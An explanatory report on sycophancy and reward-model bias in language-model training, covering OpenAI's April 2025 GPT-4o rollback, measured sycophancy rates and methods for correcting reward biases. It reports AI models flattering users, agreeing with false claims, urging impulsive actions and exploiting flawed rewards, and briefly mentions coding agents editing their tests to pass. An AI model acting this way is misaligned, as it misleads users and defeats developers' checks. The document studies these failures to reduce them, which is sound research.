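The best-known real case is an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By 27 April, OpenAI had judged this behaviour unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. The company began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

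OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. The company said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, and that the update had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

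Giving user ratings more weight can make training increase sycophancy instead of reducing it, even if the rewards themselves stay the same. Suppose that corrections score 0.4 points higher than agreeing answers on the main reward but 0.8 points lower on user ratings. If ratings have 10 per cent of the total weight, corrections score 0.28 points higher overall. If ratings have 50 per cent, agreeing answers score 0.2 points higher. At an optimisation strength of 2, a policy that agreed with false claims 30 per cent of the time would fall to 20 per cent in the first case and rise to 39 per cent in the second.

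OpenAI tested the update before release, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The update generally did well on the standard evaluations, and a small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. This user trial relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward, so it was poorly suited to detecting a model that had learned to win approval. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive feedback from users. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process.

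The episode fits the theory that training on approval increases sycophancy, and OpenAI had better access to the evidence than anyone outside the company. But it was not a controlled experiment, because several things changed at once. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said only that the ratings had likely amplified the shift. Neither account includes figures for how often the model agreed with false claims before and after the update. To isolate the effect of the ratings, OpenAI would have had to train the same update again without them and compare the two models.

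If the ratings were responsible, misspecification is a better name for the fault than misgeneralisation, because the users themselves preferred agreement.

### How sycophantic current models are

On the tests that Yang and colleagues used, recent small open models are still very sycophantic. The final versions of their three models gave up correct answers in 43 to 68 per cent of rebuttal tests, took the user's side on 92 to 94 per cent of opinion questions, and scored between 74 and 87 per cent for advice.

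These percentages do not measure how often the models mislead people in ordinary use. The rebuttal test repeatedly challenges a correct answer, while the opinion test forces a choice between two positions when either may be reasonable. The advice score counts emotional validation and indirect guidance, which may sometimes be what a user needs. All three models are much smaller than the leading commercial assistants, so their rates may not apply to those assistants.

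Low rates of answer-changing can be misleading too. Yao and colleagues found that training after the base stage greatly increased models' leads for their own answers, including wrong ones. A model with larger leads will more often resist both bad suggestions and good ones. To distinguish a model that resists sycophancy from one that rarely changes its answers for any reason, a test should also measure whether the model accepts a correct suggestion after it has made a mistake.

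The rate also depends on the information the model has about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written to elicit agreement with a particular simulated user. Placing that user's profile directly before the message increased inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. An earlier conversation that revealed someone's personality also increased it, even if that person was a different user. A long stretch of unrelated analytical text slightly reduced it.

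No training took place between these conditions, so the increase came entirely from the added context. It was more than twice the difference between the two sets of rubrics in the team's training experiment, although the two experiments used different models. OpenAI also reported that memory sometimes worsened sycophancy in ChatGPT, but it had no evidence of a general increase. Testing an assistant on isolated questions may therefore underestimate how often it will agree with a user whose profile and past conversations it can see.

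## Correcting one bias without strengthening another

A developer who finds that a reward model favours jargon or agreement can change its training comparisons, edit its activations, subtract a penalty from its scores, or combine its scores with those of other models. Each method can reduce the bias it targets, but the features that reward models favour often occur together in ordinary answers, so correcting for one can also change another. ODIN's separate output for length and the calibrated rewards for stated confidence carry the same risk. Penalties on distance from the base policy instead limit how far a policy can exploit any error, whether or not the developer has identified it.

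### Retraining on counterfactual pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the five biases they had measured by adding comparisons in which the unwanted feature loses. They followed these steps for each feature:

1. Take the Skywork comparisons used to train the reward models, and label each answer for whether it has the feature.
2. Find the pairs in which neither answer has it.
3. Ask GPT-4o to rewrite the rejected answer so that it does.
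4. Pair the original chosen answer with this rewrite, and label the chosen answer as the winner.
5. Mix in ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena, and train the reward model further on the result.

Averaged over the five features, the reward models' miscalibration rate (how often they disagreed with the human majority) fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent. The average gap between their skew rate and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

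Miscalibration fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but it rose from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent for sycophancy and from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent for structure. People judged only 100 test pairs for each feature, so the smaller changes may be due to chance.

Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two rises to overcorrection, because the original models already chose sycophantic answers slightly less often than people did, and chose lists about as often as people did. The method makes this likely, since the feature loses in every added pair, whether or not people like it. Suppose a reward model's only input is whether an answer contains jargon, and the answer with jargon won 544 of 1,000 training pairs. The best weight is ln(544/456), or 0.18. Adding 88 pairs in which jargon loses brings the weight to zero, and adding 500 brings it to −0.56. A negative weight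 is appropriate for jargon, which people usually rejected when the content was equal, but not for lists, which people usually preferred.

GPT-4o's writing style could also become a new proxy feature, because GPT-4o wrote the losing answer in every added pair but not the winning one. Reward models can pick up such differences. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each answer was of a particular language model rather than other models, and found that this correlated with the scores of all five of their reward models. The correlations were weak on average, at about 0.1, but reached 0.37 for one combination. Bharadwaj and colleagues' test could not have detected a new penalty on GPT-4o's style, because GPT-4o wrote both answers in each test pair.

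### Causal reward modelling

Causal reward modelling is meant to make the score depend only on what makes an answer good. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) add comparisons between an answer to the prompt and an answer written for another prompt, and label the relevant answer the winner. A long, confident answer about volcanoes is labelled the loser if the question was about tax, so length and tone become less useful for predicting the winner.

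Lamparth and colleagues point out that this method's guarantee depends on an assumed causal diagram and on the rule that an answer to another prompt always loses. The method also suits features of the answer alone better than agreement, which also depends on the prompt. An answer about volcanoes rarely agrees with a user's claim about tax, so in the added pairs agreement may even be correlated with winning.

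Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, use a language model to list the attributes that should determine an answer's quality. They create pairs of answers that differ in one of these attributes, so that the reward model learns to respond to it. They also create pairs that differ mainly in irrelevant ways and label these as ties. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) do something similar for length in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, using pairs with similar content but different lengths, and pairs with similar lengths but different content.

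Making the feature lose every time can push its weight below zero. Ties avoid this because the best score difference for a tie under the Bradley-Terry model is zero, so adding more of them only pulls the weight towards zero. But someone still has to decide which features are irrelevant. If the language model lists thoroughness as a cause of quality, the reward model may still favour length as a sign of thoroughness. Labelling a list and a paragraph as a tie would also be wrong where people find the list easier to use.

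### Removing a direction from the activations

Fein and colleagues edit an existing reward model without retraining it. As in their edit for hedging, the direction p is the difference between the average activations for answers with and without the feature, scaled to length 1. Each new activation h then becomes

h′ = h − α(p · h)p

where α is the strength of the edit and α = 1 removes the component along p completely. If the output layer multiplies the activation by weights w, the edit changes the score by −α(p · h)(w · p). For example, if p · h is 3 and w · p is 0.5, a full edit lowers the score by 1.5 points.

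For length, one set of answers contained verbose correct solutions to school mathematics problems, and the other contained concise correct solutions. The team then measured how often each reward model scored a correct solution above an incorrect one.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer, before → after | Verbose correct answer, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa model | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
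| Skywork, smaller Qwen | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork, larger Qwen | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| Allen Institute, Llama | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork, Llama | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

The same procedure reduced a bias against long answers in the four newer models and a bias towards them in the DeBERTa model. The newer models became more accurate on verbose correct answers, although the gain for Skywork's Llama-based model was not statistically significant. The DeBERTa model's accuracy on these answers fell to about chance, because it had been preferring them for their length, and removing that bias did not give it any ability to judge mathematics.

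The method also removed most of the penalty for hedging and reduced some models' preference for options in particular positions in a list. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed within the 5-point margin the team had set. That margin is wide, but average accuracy fell only from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent when the team removed the directions for length, position and hedging together.

The method did not work for agreement. On general-knowledge questions from the MMLU test, removing a direction for agreement lowered the rate at which the Allen Institute's model accepted wrong suggestions from 50.0 to 36.2 per cent. But on questions the model had got wrong unaided, its acceptance of right suggestions also fell, from 82.6 to 37.2 per cent. On school mathematics, its acceptance of wrong suggestions rose from 75.6 to 88.7 per cent after the edit.

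A further test suggests why. Fein and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the reward models' activations. In four of the five models, a classifier could tell verbose answers from concise ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.996. After the team removed one direction from the Allen Institute's model, the AUC fell to 0.509, close to chance. But for separating agreement with wrong suggestions from agreement with right ones, the AUC was only between 0.491 and 0.771 even before any direction was removed. If a model's final layer barely distinguishes the two kinds of agreement, removing a single direction will usually reduce both.

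Such edits can also change the scale of the rewards. In one Skywork model, removing the hedging direction reduced the average reward gap between chosen and rejected answers from 20.2 to 5.2 points, while the model's benchmark accuracy hardly changed. With the same KL penalty, training against the edited model would optimise a policy much less strongly. A developer comparing policies trained with the original and edited models might therefore attribute an improvement to the removal of the bias when it came from weaker optimisation.

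### Combining several reward models

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and combines the results, usually by taking the average or the lowest score. If one of five models overrates a nonsensical answer by 5 points and the other four score it correctly, the average is 1 point too high and the lowest score is correct. But if all five models overrate long answers by 1 point, the average and the lowest score are both 1 point too high.

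Adding models therefore has a limited effect. Suppose each model's error has a part that all the models share and a part of its own, each with a variance of 1. The variance of a single model's error is 2. Averaging five models reduces it to 1.2, but no number of models can reduce it below 1.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because all members shared some errors. Ensembles generalised better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. This fits Christian and colleagues' finding that reward models inherit some of their leanings from pretraining.

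Fein and colleagues tested five reward models. On school mathematics, the DeBERTa model favoured verbose answers and the newer models tended to penalise them, so an ensemble that averaged their suitably scaled scores would cancel some of the error. But all five generally preferred direct wrong answers to hedged ones, so the ensemble would keep that preference.

### Penalising agreement

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, train a linear probe to detect signs of sycophancy in a reward model's activations, then subtract a multiple of the probe's output from the reward. Optimising for this adjusted reward made several open models less sycophantic. But the penalty covers only what the probe detects, so if the probe responds to praise but misses agreement with a false claim, a policy can reduce its penalty by dropping the praise while still agreeing.

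The size of the penalty is also hard to choose, because too large a penalty would make a policy contradict users for its own sake. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that prevents optimisation from increasing agreement with a false claim. Among all policies that agree no more often than the base policy, they choose the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary training would produce.

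The formula follows from the previous section, where optimisation at strength t multiplied the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀, the ratio of the average of exp(t × r) for agreeing answers to that for corrections. Subtracting λ points from every agreeing answer multiplies m₁ by exp(−tλ), so the odds stay where they were if exp(−tλ) × m₁ = m₀. The smallest sufficient penalty is therefore

λ = (1/t) × ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if this is negative

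If every agreeing answer scores 1 and every correction 0.5, the penalty needed is 0.5 points at any optimisation strength. In the earlier example with a persuasive falsehood, corrections scored 1, nine in ten agreeing answers scored 0 and the tenth scored 3. That example needs no penalty at t = 0.5, but it needs one of 0.86 points at t = 2. A penalty may therefore become too small if a developer sets it once and then optimises harder.

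In that example, the penalty at t = 2 returns the rate of agreement with false claims to the base policy's 30 per cent, but the policy's false answers are much more convincing than before. The persuasive falsehood now makes up 29 per cent of answers, up from 3 per cent under the base policy, because the penalty lowers the score of every agreeing answer by the same amount.

The penalty also does not remove any sycophancy that the base policy learned during fine-tuning. The developer has to know when the user is wrong, because penalising agreement with a true claim would discourage correct answers.

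### A length penalty that increased confidence

Lamparth and colleagues use the term reward bias substitution for a correction that reduces a policy's exploitation of one proxy feature but moves the optimisation pressure onto another. They demonstrated it by training a Llama policy with 3 billion parameters on the scores of Skywork's Llama-based reward model. They used GRPO and subtracted a charge for length:

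reward = r(x, y) − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four policies at each setting, for 600 steps each.

| Measure | No penalty (λ = 0) | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUC of confidence for correctness | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, answered in free text | 0.56 | 0.41 |

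Neither accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, nor the rate at which the policy gave in to users changed by a statistically significant amount. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have thought the correction had worked.

Hedging is a plausible explanation. At the strongest setting, a ten-token hedge incurs a 0.8-point penalty. This reward model also already preferred answers without hedges, so dropping one raises the reward in two ways.

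The experiment is good evidence that the penalty caused the changes, because the policies trained without it kept the starting model's confidence and accuracy. It is weaker evidence that optimisation pressure moved from length to confidence. If the confidence and accuracy figures refer to the same questions, the gap between them grew from 0.24 to 0.43, and lower accuracy accounts for 0.15 of that 0.19 increase. The policy may have become less accurate because it wrote less before giving an answer, which would mean the penalty overcorrected for length.

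The choice of reward model may have made overcorrection more likely. On school mathematics problems, this model was already less accurate when the correct answer was verbose. The penalty might do less harm with a reward model that strongly favours length, such as the DeBERTa model. The experiment also used only one small policy and one set of training prompts.

Length may be linked to sycophancy as well. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit users who had described a personal conflict and whom other users had judged to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the person's conduct were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjustment for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore favour endorsement, perhaps because criticism needs more explanation. The null result for sycophancy in the training experiment does not rule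 this out, because that test measured how often the policy changed its answers under pressure.

### Why a fixed test set can miss the problem

Developers usually check a correction on an audit distribution, a fixed set of prompts and responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from such a set can always distinguish a successful correction from substitution or overcorrection, even if the developer knows the true quality of every response in it.

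A simplified version of their construction has two unwanted features, length l and confidence c, alongside useful content q. True quality is q. The reward model and its corrected version are

original reward = q + l + c

corrected reward = q + c

Suppose that under the base policy each feature is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that content and confidence are uncorrelated. Optimisation at strength t then moves the average of each feature by t times its covariance with the reward. Removing l from the reward therefore changes average content by −t × Cov(q, l), average confidence by −t × Cov(c, l) and average length by −t. The table gives the results at t = 1 for four possible base policies.

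| Correlation of length with content | Correlation of length with confidence | Change in true quality | Change in confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | 0 | Success |
| −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | Improvement with a side effect |
| +0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | Overcorrection |

Removing the reward for length improves quality if the base policy's longer answers tend to ramble, but it makes the policy cut useful material if those answers tend to contain more content. If the base policy's shorter answers tend to sound more certain, the policy becomes more confident as its answers get shorter.

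All four rows use the same reward model, correction and audit set, so every score on the audit set is also the same, whether it measures accuracy, correlation with length or distance from true quality. The outcomes differ because they depend on which features occur together in the base policy's own answers, which the audit set does not include.

The theorem assumes that each prompt gets a single response, that rewards are bounded and that training reaches the exact optimum for a given KL penalty. It proves that audits can fail, but not that they usually do. The proof also changes the base policy while keeping the audit set fixed, so it does not apply if the developer draws the audit set from the base policy. In that case, a developer who knew the true quality of the answers could weight each one by exp(r/β), rescale the weights within each prompt, and estimate what the optimised policy would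 do. Under strong optimisation this would take an enormous sample, because the answers that dominate the optimised policy are rare in the base policy.

### Testing the optimised policy

A second theorem is that the outcomes can be told apart by measuring true quality and every other unwanted feature in the answers of two optimised policies, one trained with the original reward and one with the corrected reward. This works because these measurements are the columns that define the outcomes in the table. The correction has succeeded if quality rises and no other unwanted feature changes, but it has caused harmful substitution if quality falls and confidence rises.

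This result also assumes that no feature duplicates the others and that each can vary while the rest stay the same. More importantly, the developer has to know which features are unwanted and be able to measure true quality. Nobody can measure true quality directly on open-ended questions, so developers need a substitute such as accuracy on factual questions. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that their categories depend on averages. If a policy became more sycophantic with some users and less so with others, the average might not change.

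They recommend that developers who propose a correction run best-of-N sampling or brief reinforcement learning with the corrected reward, on at least two base policies from different model families. They also recommend that the developers report changes in length, confidence, sycophancy and reward scale. Passing such a test would rule out substitution only among the features tested.

A length correction that works across a whole dataset can overcorrect among answers to the same prompt. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) fit a smooth curve of score against length and subtract it from the score. Lamparth and colleagues report tests of this method on the five reward models that Fein and colleagues had studied. When answers to all the AlpacaEval prompts were pooled, the average absolute correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N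 compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts, all four newer models favoured shorter answers after calibration. In three of them, the correlation was further from zero than before.

On school mathematics, the calibrated models favoured longer answers to the same prompt. Calibration reduced the Allen Institute model's accuracy from 71.5 to 67.9 per cent when it chose the best of 64 answers. Removing the length direction from the model's activations instead kept accuracy at 71.3 per cent. Across all five models, this edit raised average accuracy from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent. In a length-controlled comparison on AlpacaEval, however, answers selected by the edited Allen Institute model won only 46.2 per cent of the time against those selected by the unedited model.

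The failure of length calibration is a practical example of a misleading audit, but not of the theorem. A correlation calculated within prompts would have revealed the fault without training a policy, whereas the theorem concerns cases where no such statistic would help.

### A review of 30 published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference learning. None came with the evidence needed to certify that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere:

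- Five made true quality fall in at least one setting. For two of these, the evidence comes from the tests with best-of-N described above.
- Twelve improved a measure of quality in the optimised policy, but their developers did not report changes across a stated set of other unwanted features.
- The remaining 13 had no measurement of how the correction changed the optimised policy's quality.

None of the 30 studies measured the optimised policy's confidence, the feature that changed in the length-penalty experiment.

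The review shows that the evidence is incomplete, but it doesn't show that the methods fail, because a study that never measured confidence is no evidence that confidence rose. The 12 methods that improved quality may well be useful, although the improvement could turn out not to be real if the judge shared the bias, for instance by favouring confident answers.

The standard for success is also strict. Lamparth and colleagues count any change in another unwanted feature as redirection, so a length correction that also made a policy less sycophantic would not be a clean success. Many developers would welcome that result, and would reasonably accept a small rise in confidence in return for much better answers. They need the missing measurements to decide whether the trade is worthwhile.

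### Replacing human ratings

Another approach is to have a language model compare answers instead of people. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) did this for harmlessness in *Constitutional AI*. They gave a model written principles, asked it which of two answers followed them better, and trained a preference model on its choices. This removes errors made by tired or hurried raters, and anyone can read and criticise the principles.

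The AI judge still has its own biases. For example, the AI judges that Bharadwaj's team tested chose sycophantic answers far more often than people did. A principle against flattery might reduce this, but only if the judge can recognise flattery. The preference model trained on the judge's choices can misgeneralise in the same way as one trained on human choices.

Principles derived from existing ratings reflect the raters' preferences. Lamparth and colleagues cite *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), which works backwards from preference data to the principles that would explain them. A principle that put neutrality above information matched 58.0 per cent of the relevant human choices in one dataset, but only 40.8 per cent in Chatbot Arena data. A developer who adopted this principle would be favouring the preferences of one group of raters.

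Under a rubric, padding an answer doesn't raise its score unless the padding meets more criteria. This removes some of the reward for length, but longer answers have more chances to meet each criterion, and a policy can learn to mention every likely item whether or not the user needs it. Rubrics can also introduce a bias, deliberately or by accident. In an experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, rubrics that emphasised supportiveness and similar values introduced a bias towards agreement.

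A shared rubric does not guarantee agreement either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*, Jafari Meimandi, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate the same responses with the same rubric. Their agreement was only 0.09 to 0.30 on a coefficient that is 1 when raters agree perfectly. Through interviews, the researchers traced the differences to incompatible clinical approaches rather than carelessness. More precise wording in the rubric might not resolve this disagreement, and averaging the ratings would hide it.

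Where answers can be checked automatically, training on those checks removes more of the problem. A wrong answer then gains nothing from sounding sure, running long or matching the user's guess. But the check doesn't assess tone, so a correct answer can still flatter the user. A policy can also exploit a faulty check, as coding agents do when they edit their tests. Training on checkable answers can coincide with other changes in behaviour, such as OLMo 3's increased tendency to side with users on opinion questions.

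Developers can limit the effect of a reward model's biases by combining it with a program that checks whether answers are correct. Suppose a wrong answer always earns 0, while a correct one earns 10 points plus a preference score between 0 and 5 from the reward model. A wrong answer then can't outscore a correct one, however confident or agreeable it is, and the reward model affects only the choice between correct answers. It may still favour the longer or more flattering of two correct answers, so the developer has to test for those biases. This method also doesn't help when a user asks whether to send an angry message to a colleague, because no program can check the advice.
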